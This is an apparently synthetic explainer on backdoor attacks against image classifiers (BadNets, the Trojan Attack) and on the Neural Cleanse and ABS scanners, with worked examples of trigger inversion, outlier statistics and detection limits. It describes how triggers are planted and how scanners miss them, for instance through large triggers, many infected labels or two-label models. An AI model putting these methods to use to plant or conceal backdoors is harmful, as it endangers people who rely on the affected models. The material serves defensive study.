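# Neural Cleanse, Artificial Brain Stimulation and the assumption that backdoor triggers are small

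## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what must a scanner decide?

Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), both from 2019, are methods for checking whether somebody has hidden a backdoor in a trained image classifier. Each searches for a pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to one particular label. If a small pattern does this, the method treats it as evidence of tampering. Later work has challenged this inference, because attackers can use large patterns or changes with no fixed pixels, and a model that nobody tampered with can also be vulnerable to small patterns that work just as well.

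An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image and returns one score for each label on a fixed list. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, ran tests on several datasets, including the German Traffic Sign Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign. A classifier for GTSRB returns 43 scores, which add up to 1. The network is a function $F$ from images to lists of scores, and its predicted label for an image $x$ is the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_i F(x)_i$. The network has layers of neurons between the image and the scores. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the correct labels on a large set of examples. The trained network is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer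 reads source code.

Now suppose someone has trained the classifier to answer "speed limit" for nearly any picture with a small white square in the bottom right corner. It still labels stop signs and yield signs correctly when the square is absent. This behaviour is a backdoor. The white square is its trigger, "speed limit" is its target label, and the network is a backdoored model. A clean model is one in which nobody has planted a backdoor.

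The attack success rate is the share of images from other labels that the classifier assigns to the target label when the trigger is added. If 1,000 pictures of other signs carry the square and the classifier labels 974 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 97.4%. Wang and colleagues got 97.40% on GTSRB with a white square that covered 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

### Two ways of planting one

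Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted their backdoors through the training data. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the target label and adds them to the training set. The training procedure can stay ordinary. The square reliably goes with the label "speed limit" in the data, so the network learns it like any other feature. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to serve as a trigger, and the attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

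They then trained three backdoored models on American traffic signs, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each model classified more than 90% of stop signs stamped with its trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the model labelled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

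This stop-sign backdoor is narrower than the white square in the running example because it only moves images of one label to one other label. Neural Cleanse and ABS are built mainly for the broad kind, where a single trigger moves images of every other label to the target. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *ABS* and treat triggers that work on only one label as a harder problem outside their main goal. From here on, "backdoor" means the broad kind.

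Poisoning the data requires access to the training process. An attacker who only downloads a published model lacks that access, and usually lacks the training data too, because people who publish models often don't release it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that requires neither, which later papers call the Trojan Attack. Its main example is a face recognition network.

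The attacker first fixes the outline of the trigger, such as the shape of a logo, and looks for an inner neuron whose activation responds strongly to the pixels inside it. An optimiser then creates the trigger by adjusting those pixels until the neuron's activation is far above its usual level (from 0.1 to 10 in the paper's example).

The attacker next makes images to replace the missing training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of unrelated faces and alters it until the network gives that person's label a score close to 1. Most of these images look nothing like the person, but they work for retraining. Finally, the attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, using each image once plain with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and the target label. The attack takes minutes to hours, and across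 several applications it added on average 2.35% to the test errors on the original data.

The BadNets attacker picks any trigger and trains the network to respond to it, while the Trojan Attack connects a sensitivity the network already has to the target label. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four BadNets models, poisoned through their training data, and two Trojan Attack models that its inventors supplied. The evaluation of ABS also covers both attacks.

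### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature has paid an outside firm to train a model, or has downloaded one, and wants to know whether it is safe to use. She has the weights, so she can run the model on any image and inspect every activation. She also has some correctly labelled images, though the two methods differ in how many they use. Wang and colleagues ran their optimiser on the full training set, but report similar results with test images. Liu and colleagues designed ABS to run on one image per label because, they say, many published models come with no more than that.

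The defender does not have the attacker's training data. She does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target label are.

The obvious first check is accuracy on held-out images, and it fails because none of those images carries the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks with and without a backdoor, and the two versions are hard to tell apart on ordinary inputs:

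| Task | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces of 1,283 people (YouTube Face) | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Faces of 65 people (PubFig) | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

The backdoored PubFig model was 2.62 points less accurate than its clean counterpart, but the defender has no clean model to compare it with. On its own, 95.69% is a normal accuracy for a decent face classifier. Backdoors don't always lower accuracy, either. Some of the backdoored digit classifiers that Gu and colleagues trained made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than the classifier without a backdoor.

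Trying triggers one by one is also impractical. Even if the defender knew that the trigger was a 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner, three colour channels with 256 levels each would allow 256 to the power of 48 patches, a number with 116 digits. Neural Cleanse and ABS avoid this search by using trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger from the model by optimisation.

### What counts as a right answer

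A defender looking for a backdoor may want to know whether the model has one, which label it targets, or what the trigger is. A scanner can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Wang and colleagues set out to answer all three and to repair the model.

In Neural Cleanse's own results, the scanner correctly reported a backdoor in the YouTube Face model, but its list of suspect labels contained 23 that nobody had attacked as well as the true target. It therefore detected the backdoor without establishing which of the 24 labels was the target. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice, because the 23 labels really were easier to attack than the rest and a user would want to be warned about them. The warning is useful to a user who wants a robust model, but much less useful to one who wants to know what the supplier did.

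A reconstructed trigger can work on the model as well as the attacker's and still look different. This hardly affects the decision to reject the model, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to recognise the attacker's sticker on a road sign.

Most published comparisons score scanners on the yes-or-no question of whether a model is backdoored. A false positive is a clean model that the scanner reports as backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it reports as clean. The scanner normally produces a suspicion score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 gives one false positive (the clean model at 0.6) and one false negative (the backdoored model at 0.4). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the missed model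 but keeps the false positive. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false positive but still misses the backdoored model.

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones without fixing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models correctly flagged against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A scanner that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

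AUC became the main score in TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organisers first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Teams whose detectors ranked models fairly well then spent their time adjusting the detectors' probabilities, so the organisers switched to AUC.

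AUC doesn't account for how common backdoors are. Roughly half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's evaluators built contain one. If only 10 of 1,000 downloaded models were backdoored, a scanner that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would raise about 59 alarms, of which 9 would be real. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a benchmark can therefore make a scanner nearly useless on a public model repository.

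### Patterns that work on clean models

Clean classifiers also make strange mistakes, so false positives are not only a matter of setting thresholds. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker computes the alteration for that one image, without changing the model. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, unlike backdoors, which attackers insert.

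Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks in two ways. They write that a trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial alteration does not work when it is moved to another image. They also write that a backdoor has to be injected into the model, whereas an adversarial attack leaves the model unchanged. The second distinction is sound. The first holds for ordinary adversarial examples, but a well-known exception already existed.

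Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that changes a clean classifier's answer on most images. The pattern had to be small, $\|v\|_p \le \xi$, and it had to change the label with high probability over natural images: $P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$, where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the classifier's label for $x$.

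The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, it moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would do so, adds this to the pattern, and cuts the total back to the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes enough labels. The algorithm was tested on six standard networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with no pixel value allowed to change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting patterns changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of images not used to compute them.

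Unlike a white square, these universal perturbations cover the whole image faintly, and they have no target label, since any change of label counts as a success. Even so, "Universal Adversarial Perturbations" found that one network assigned most of the altered images to a handful of "dominant" labels. The paper hypothesizes that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes stickers that make an ordinary classifier report a class of the attacker's choosing. The attacker optimises a sticker against the classifier, prints it and places it anywhere in a scene. In the best-known demonstration, the classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a sticker on it as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Such a patch is very nearly a backdoor trigger, because it is localised, works across scenes and has a target label, but nobody trained the network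 to respond to it.

Reese and colleagues report that this confusion was a problem throughout TrojAI. If a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch may be an injected trigger or an adversarial one, and the model behaves much the same way in both cases. A poorly trained network that keeps getting one category wrong can also be flagged by mistake. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could, and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that the planted triggers would stand out. This was a sensible way to build a test, but it may have made detection easier than it would be on models that no one had hardened.

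Whether a model is backdoored depends on what someone did to it, but a scanner has only the model's weights and a few images. To infer whether a trigger was planted, the scanner needs a measurable property that distinguishes planted triggers from the patterns that clean models respond to anyway. Neural Cleanse uses size, assuming that planted triggers are smaller.

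## How does Neural Cleanse use trigger size to find a backdoor?

Suppose a trigger $T$ sends every image to label $t$. Many other patterns might do the same, and one of them is the smallest. That smallest pattern can't be larger than $T$, because $T$ is one of the candidates. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T|,$$

where $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the size of the smallest change that moves any image to $t$, and $|T|$ is the size of the trigger. In the traffic-sign example, a white square of 16 pixels moves other signs to "speed limit", so the smallest pattern that does this covers at most 16 pixels.

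The bound follows from the definition of a minimum, but real triggers don't work on every image. The white square works on 97.4% of them, so the bound applies to patterns that must work on 97.4% of images, but may not hold for patterns that must work on 99%.

By itself, though, the bound can't detect anything. Every label in every classifier has a smallest pattern of this kind, since covering the whole image with a picture of a yield sign will make even a clean model answer "yield". Wang and colleagues therefore add a second inequality:

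$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The sign $\ll$ means "much less than", and the right-hand side is the smallest change that works for any label other than $t$. Neural Cleanse motivates this inequality with a geometric picture. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label, and in a clean model a stop sign lies far from the "speed limit" region. Training on stamped images adds a new direction in which a short step leads from anywhere into the target's region. The picture is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a backdoor, because an attacker can plant a large trigger and a label that nobody attacked can have a small one.

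Call a label infected if a backdoor targets it and uninfected otherwise. For trigger size to give the right verdict, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker chose a small trigger.
2. The optimiser finds that trigger, or something smaller that works as well.
3. Every uninfected label needs a large pattern.
4. The number that stands for "size" is the right one. Neural Cleanse uses the L1 norm of the mask, which is roughly the number of pixels that the pattern overwrites.

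Wang and colleagues expect attackers to choose small triggers because small ones are harder to notice. This guess about motives makes sense for a sticker on a road sign, which a driver might see, but less sense for images that go straight from a file into a classifier without anyone looking at them. In their own experiments with bigger squares, a large enough trigger got past the method.

The optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the smallest pattern either. It improves a pattern in small steps and can stop at one that no small step improves, even if a much smaller one exists. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports running every reconstruction three times from different starting points and keeping the smallest result, to reduce this risk. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes a search that drops the mask and directly minimises the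 changes to individual pixels. This search produced triggers that changed fewer pixels and worked more often, so mask-based methods do not return the smallest patterns available.

Neural Cleanse only compares labels within one model, so overestimating every label's trigger size by the same factor doesn't change the verdict. An overestimate matters if the optimiser does worse on the infected label than on the others. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving every pixel of the square trigger a random colour, because a complicated pattern might be harder to recover. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried.

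Neural Cleanse assumes that uninfected labels need large patterns, but this depends on the images and the network, so the assumption can fail even if an attacker does nothing to undermine it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger with near-perfect success for a label that nobody had poisoned, so Neural Cleanse must consider a trigger's size as well as its success rate when deciding whether a label is infected.

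### What the optimiser minimises

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern $D$ holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask $m$ holds one number per pixel, from 0 to 1, for how far the pattern overwrites the original. Applying the trigger to an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,D_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ is the colour channel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. With a mask value of 0.2, an original brightness of 100 and a pattern brightness of 255, the new brightness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues allow the values in between so that a gradient-based optimiser can adjust the mask in small steps.

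For a label $t$, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, F(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the score that the classifier gives to $t$. It is close to 0 when that score is close to 1, and about 4.6 when the score is 0.01. The second term is the mask's L1 norm $|m|$, the sum of all its values, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the optimiser adjusts only $m$ and $D$. It then starts again for the next label, so a classifier with 43 labels yields 43 reconstructed triggers.

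The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between attack success and a small mask. If it is very small, the resulting trigger works but spreads across the image. If it is very large, the best solution is an empty mask, which has no size penalty but doesn't change how any image is classified. No single value suits every label, so Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the run to keep the attack success rate above 99%.

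In the code released with the method (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*), $\lambda$ starts at zero so that the optimiser can first find any pattern that works. Once the pattern has moved at least 99% of the images to the target label for ten steps in a row, the program raises $\lambda$ above zero. With the file's default settings, it then multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.84 after ten unsuccessful ones. The mask shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, grows back a little, and shrinks again. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. If none did, it returns the last one it tried, and the size of a pattern that doesn't work reliably is then compared with the others.

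Wang and colleagues report that detection isn't sensitive to the exact success threshold. All labels still need to meet the same threshold, because mask sizes are comparable only if the patterns succeed equally often. People who use Neural Cleanse as a routine check on new attacks don't always ensure this. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained vision networks, reports fixing the weight on the mask's norm at 0.02, running at most 300 iterations per label, and stopping early once average confidence in the target reaches 99%. A label that hasn't reached 99% after 300 iterations is compared at a lower success rate than the rest, so its mask may be small simply because its pattern succeeds less often.

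Using the L1 norm also has some odd consequences. For an opaque patch, the norm is the number of pixels covered, so the white square has a norm of 16. The norm depends only on the mask, not on how much the colours change, so overwriting a white pixel with white adds as much to it as overwriting the pixel with black. This measure suits the opaque patches that Wang and colleagues planted in their own models, but it would make a faint trigger spread over the whole image look large. On a GTSRB image, a pattern blended in at 5% strength over all 1,024 pixels has a norm of 51.2, more than three times that of the square, although a person would notice the square first.

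### Picking out the small trigger

After the optimisation, each label $i$ has one number, the L1 norm $s_i$ of its reconstructed mask. Neural Cleanse now needs to decide whether any of these numbers is unusually small. It uses a measure of spread called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. First take the median of all the norms. Then take each norm's distance from that median, and find the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

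$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by the constant 1.4826 gives one standard deviation, so if the norms are normally distributed, an index of 2 means that a norm is two standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, so it doesn't flag labels with unusually large triggers.

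In an invented example, a classifier has ten labels. Nine are uninfected and have norms of 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 72. The infected label has a norm of 15. The median of the ten norms is 63, halfway between 62 and 64. The distances from 63, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 48, and their median is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of 7.41. The infected label is 48 below the median, so its index is 48 / 7.41, or about 6.5. The cut-off is 63 − 2 × 7.41, or about 48, so the uninfected label at 55, with an index of 1.1, is not flagged.

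The infected label would stand out much less if it were measured with the ordinary mean and standard deviation. It pulls the mean down to 59 and inflates the standard deviation to 15.5, so it is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. A single extreme value hardly affects the median and the MAD, which is why Wang and colleagues chose them.

The size that counts as suspicious depends on how widely the classifier's norms are scattered. A trigger with a norm of 45 would be flagged in this example, but not in a classifier whose other norms were more widely scattered. If the scaled deviation were 31.5 instead of 7.41, the cut-off would be 63 − 2 × 31.5 = 0, and even a trigger that covered no pixels couldn't exceed an index of 2.

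Running the optimiser once per label is slow for face recognition networks. On one graphics card, each label of the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. A full analysis of the Trojan Attack models, with 2,622 labels each, could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the optimiser finds an approximate trigger within a few iterations and then only fine-tunes it. Their faster version therefore runs all labels briefly, ranks them by mask size and tracks the hundred smallest. It stops when more than 50 of those hundred stay the same from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. It then runs the full optimisation on the final hundred, and on another hundred labels drawn at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. On YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same anomaly index as the full search, 3.92 against 3.91.

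To find a backdoor that works only on images of one source label, Neural Cleanse needs a separate run for every pair of source and target labels. For GTSRB that would mean 43 × 42 = 1,806 runs instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this variant successfully on one such backdoor in a digit classifier and left a fuller evaluation for later.

### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues measured an anomaly index above 3 in all six of their backdoored models and below 2 in all the clean counterparts. In each backdoored model, the label with the smallest reconstructed trigger was the backdoor's target.

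The cut-off was less precise. It flagged the infected label in all six models, but it also flagged the 23 uninfected labels mentioned earlier in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square, one of the Trojan Attack models. The search that used less computation flagged only 9 uninfected labels in YouTube Face. The number of extra flags evidently depends a good deal on how the optimisation runs, even when the infected label's index barely changes.

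The reconstructed pattern need not be the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the two by finding the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each, then dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. For the BadNets models this overlap ranged from 0.58 to 0.89, so the reconstruction activated many of the same neurons as the original. For the two Trojan Attack models it was only 0.10 and 0.12, so the optimiser had found a pattern that produced the same label through mostly different neurons. This is consistent with the size argument, which only implies that the reconstructed pattern will be no larger than the injected one.

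### What a cut-off of 2 means

According to Wang and colleagues, a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and an index above 3 indicates a more than 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These percentages come from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three. They describe how rarely an ordinary label would have such a high index. The probability that a label with such an index is infected also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the defender has checked.

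The more labels a model has, the more uninfected labels Neural Cleanse is likely to flag by chance. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, so if the norms of uninfected labels were normally distributed, a cut-off of 2 would flag about 2.3% of them. The last column below shows this share multiplied by the number of labels.

| Model | Labels | Uninfected labels flagged in the backdoored model | Flags expected by chance if norms were normal |
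|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PubFig | 65 | 0 | 1.5 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 23 | 29 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 1 | 60 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 0 | 60 |

None of the clean models had a flagged label. This would be unremarkable for the tasks with few labels, even if the norms were independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, a clean digit classifier would have no flagged labels 79% of the time and a clean GTSRB classifier 37% of the time. But the chance would be less than one in a trillion for the clean YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, and even smaller for the clean face network with 2,622 labels.

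So the norms in these clean models must have included fewer very small ones than a normal distribution would produce. This isn't surprising, because a norm can't go below zero but can be very large for a label that is hard to reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is lopsided and cite statistical work showing that the MAD also copes with lopsided data. The MAD is therefore a usable measure of spread, but finding out how often clean labels fall below a cut-off of 2 requires testing the method on many clean models.

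The 23 extra labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model are harder to interpret. They may well be easier to attack than the rest, as Wang and colleagues believe. But every model has some labels that are easiest to attack, and the tail of a normal distribution would contain roughly 23 of the 1,283 labels anyway.

Later tests found more false alarms than the original ones. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* includes ten clean GTSRB classifiers built on MobileNet, a compact type of network, and Neural Cleanse flagged six of them. If the norms for the 43 labels follow a normal distribution, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.977⁴³, or about 63%. Six out of ten is close to that, although with so few models the agreement could easily be luck. The same cut-off had raised no alarm for a clean network of a different type trained on the same road signs.

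In the same experiments, ranking models by their largest anomaly index worked better than applying the fixed threshold. The AUC for distinguishing clean models from ordinary backdoored ones was between 0.80 and 1.00 for three types of network on GTSRB and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. A defender with a collection of clean models could use them to choose a better threshold, but Neural Cleanse was designed for a defender who has only one suspect model and so has to rely on the threshold of 2.

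Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that on large networks the cut-off can both flag clean networks and miss backdoored ones. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four architectures, from 19 to 152 layers deep, on each of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger was a plain white patch covering 3.5% of the image. A cut-off of 2 separated the two versions in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both versions scored above 2 in two of the GTSRB pairs and below 2 in the other five pairs. The deeper the network, the more the reconstructed trigger looked like ordinary features of the target label and the less it looked like the patch.

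Qiu and colleagues tested one clean and one backdoored model per setting, which is limited evidence, and the failures might partly reflect how they configured the optimiser. Still, they reproduced the method from its released code, and their trigger was small, opaque and effective on more than 99% of images, which is the kind of backdoor the size argument describes. They also rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three detection methods they examined, so the failures don't suggest that it is unusually weak.

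Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the missed backdoors, but *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that this causes too many false alarms on clean classifiers to be useful. Neural Cleanse uses the same cut-off however many labels there are, so the paper proposes a test that takes the number of labels into account. The test estimates how the labels' values would be distributed if none were infected, then calculates how likely the most extreme of that many values would be to be at least as extreme as the one observed. A value that would occur once in 50 draws is suspicious among ten labels but expected among a thousand.

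### Removing the backdoor

Neural Cleanse also uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the model, which Wang and colleagues call unlearning. They take 10% of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few), stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of these, keep the correct labels and train the model on the result for a single pass. This teaches the model to give the right answer even when the trigger is present. Across the six models, the success rate of the attacker's own trigger fell from over 97% to at most 6.7%, and the largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on GTSRB. Retraining on clean images without the reconstructed trigger left the four BadNets backdoors working on more than 93% of images, so repairing those models depended on the trigger. For the two Trojan Attack backdoors, clean images alone cut the success rates to 10.9% and 0%. Unlearning also did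 little harm when labels had been wrongly flagged, reducing accuracy by less than 1% in YouTube Face and Trojan Square.

### Several infected labels

The outlier test compares each label with the others, so it works only if most of the others are uninfected. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to put many backdoors into one model.

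In the ten-label example, the test fails if the attacker infects half the labels. Suppose each infected label has a trigger of norm 15, and the attacker starts with the labels whose uninfected norms were smallest. With two infected labels the index is still 6.5. It drops to 5.4 with three and 4.0 with four, because more labels are now far from the median, which raises the MAD. With five, the median falls to 39.5, in the gap between the infected and uninfected norms. Every infected label is then 24.5 from the median and the MAD is also 24.5, so the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and the test flags none of the infected labels.

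Real norms are more scattered than these invented ones, so the index starts lower and drops below 2 sooner. In GTSRB, detection became very difficult once the attacker infected more than 8 of the 43 labels, or 18.6%. The method worked with up to 3 of 10 labels infected in the digit classifier, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

An attacker loses little by going beyond these limits. Wang and colleagues found that the MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could learn a separate trigger for every label with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The triggers became less effective only in YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of the labels had one. The assumption that attackers will plant few backdoors therefore seems doubtful. Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the extra backdoors, and each one makes the others harder to detect with the outlier test.

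Infecting more labels doesn't make the triggers harder to reconstruct. In the GTSRB models with many infected labels, the optimiser still recovered the right trigger for each one, and every infected label still had a smaller norm than every uninfected label. A defender could see the two groups by looking at the reconstructed patterns or at a list of the norms. She could also skip detection and apply unlearning to every label as a precaution. When Wang and colleagues did this to a GTSRB model with all 43 labels infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

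Several triggers for a single label are a milder problem. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all aimed at the same GTSRB label. One run of the optimiser finds only one of them, because any one satisfies the objective. The label still stands out, and after three rounds of detection and unlearning, each of the nine triggers worked on fewer than 5% of images.

The outlier test cannot detect a backdoor in a classifier with only two labels, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". The median of two norms is their midpoint, so both lie at the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is therefore 0.67 whatever the two norms are. Neural Cleanse would pass the model as clean even if one reconstructed trigger covered a single pixel and the other covered the whole image.

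*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) deals with both difficulties by testing each label separately instead of comparing labels. It introduces a statistic called expected transferability, which the defender can estimate for each label, and derives a theoretical threshold meant to hold for any dataset and any attack. Two-label classifiers and models with many infected labels pose no special problem because the result for one label doesn't depend on the others.

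## How does Artificial Brain Stimulation rebuild a trigger from single neurons?

Neural Cleanse evaluates a candidate trigger using only the network's output scores, and more than one kind of pattern can produce the right score. Liu and colleagues show this on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger for "airplane" is a yellow rectangle. Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and a wing-like shape in the other 40%, depending on the optimiser's random starting values. The optimiser can settle on a wing because it also makes the network output "airplane", but a wing may be no smaller than the patterns for the other nine labels.

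ABS first examines the neurons inside the network, then uses them to guide the search for a trigger. Its name refers to electrical brain stimulation, a 19th-century technique in which researchers apply a current to part of a brain and observe the effect. ABS similarly overrides the activation of one artificial neuron, runs the rest of the network and records the output scores.

### What a backdoor leaves inside the network

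Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) relies on two observations. The first is that training on a poisoned dataset turns the trigger into a strong feature of the target label, because the trigger is all that distinguishes a stamped image from its plain original. Liu and colleagues expect one inner neuron, or a small set of them, to represent that feature, and they call these compromised neurons. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, that activation is the main reason the network outputs the target label. This expectation is plausible but unproven, and later evidence against ABS mostly concerns it.

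The second observation is that a compromised neuron has the same effect whatever the image shows. For a layer with two neurons, α and β, the score for "car" can be plotted as the height of a surface over their activations. In a clean model the surface has a hill, because the network answers "car" only when both activations are in the right region. In Liu and colleagues' example of a backdoored model, the surface also has a sharp ridge where α is near 70, whatever the value of β.

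Any image gives a starting point on this landscape. Varying α from there while holding β fixed must cross the ridge, so a single image can reveal it. ABS uses one image per label, which lets it check that a neuron has the same effect on images with different labels.

### Varying one neuron at a time

To examine α, ABS runs the network on an image and stores every activation in α's layer. It then replaces α's activation with a variable $x$, keeps the others fixed, and recomputes the later layers. This gives a function $Z_i(x)$ for each label $i$, which is that label's score when α has activation $x$. The scores are logits, the last layer's raw outputs before the network rescales them to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues call $Z_i$ the neuron stimulation function.

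The shape of these functions follows from the arithmetic of the network. Most image classifiers apply the ReLU function to each neuron's weighted sum, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. A neuron γ in the layer after α and β therefore has the activation

$$f_\gamma(x) = \text{relu}\big(w_{\alpha\gamma}\,x + w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta + b_\gamma\big),$$

where the $w$ are weights, $b_\gamma$ is a constant that training has set, and $v_\beta$ is β's stored activation. Only $x$ varies. If $w_{\alpha\gamma}$ is positive, $f_\gamma$ is 0 up to the point

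$$x_1 = -\frac{w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta + b_\gamma}{w_{\alpha\gamma}}$$

and a rising straight line after it. The next layer adds up several such bent lines, which gives another line with bends, and applies ReLU again, which can add a bend wherever the sum crosses 0. So every stimulation function consists of straight pieces joined at turning points.

In the example from the ABS paper, α has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture of an airplane, β has 0, and the score for "car" is 0.1. At an α of 70, the "car" score is 1.2. The paper gives no weights, but a small invented network can produce these numbers. Suppose the next layer has three neurons with activations relu(x − 60), relu(x − 70) and relu(x − 80), and that the score for "car" is

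$$Z_{\text{car}}(x) = 0.1 + 0.11\,\text{relu}(x-60) - 0.22\,\text{relu}(x-70) + 0.11\,\text{relu}(x-80).$$

Below 60, all three terms are 0 and the score stays at 0.1. At 70, the first term contributes 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, so the score is 1.2. The score then falls to 0.1 at 80 and stays there because the terms cancel. The function is flat except for this one narrow peak. If the score for "airplane" is a weighted sum of the same three neurons, it can drop from 0.9 to 0.1 where the first score peaks, and the network then outputs "car". Liu and colleagues note that a compromised neuron often lowers the other labels' scores while it raises the target's.

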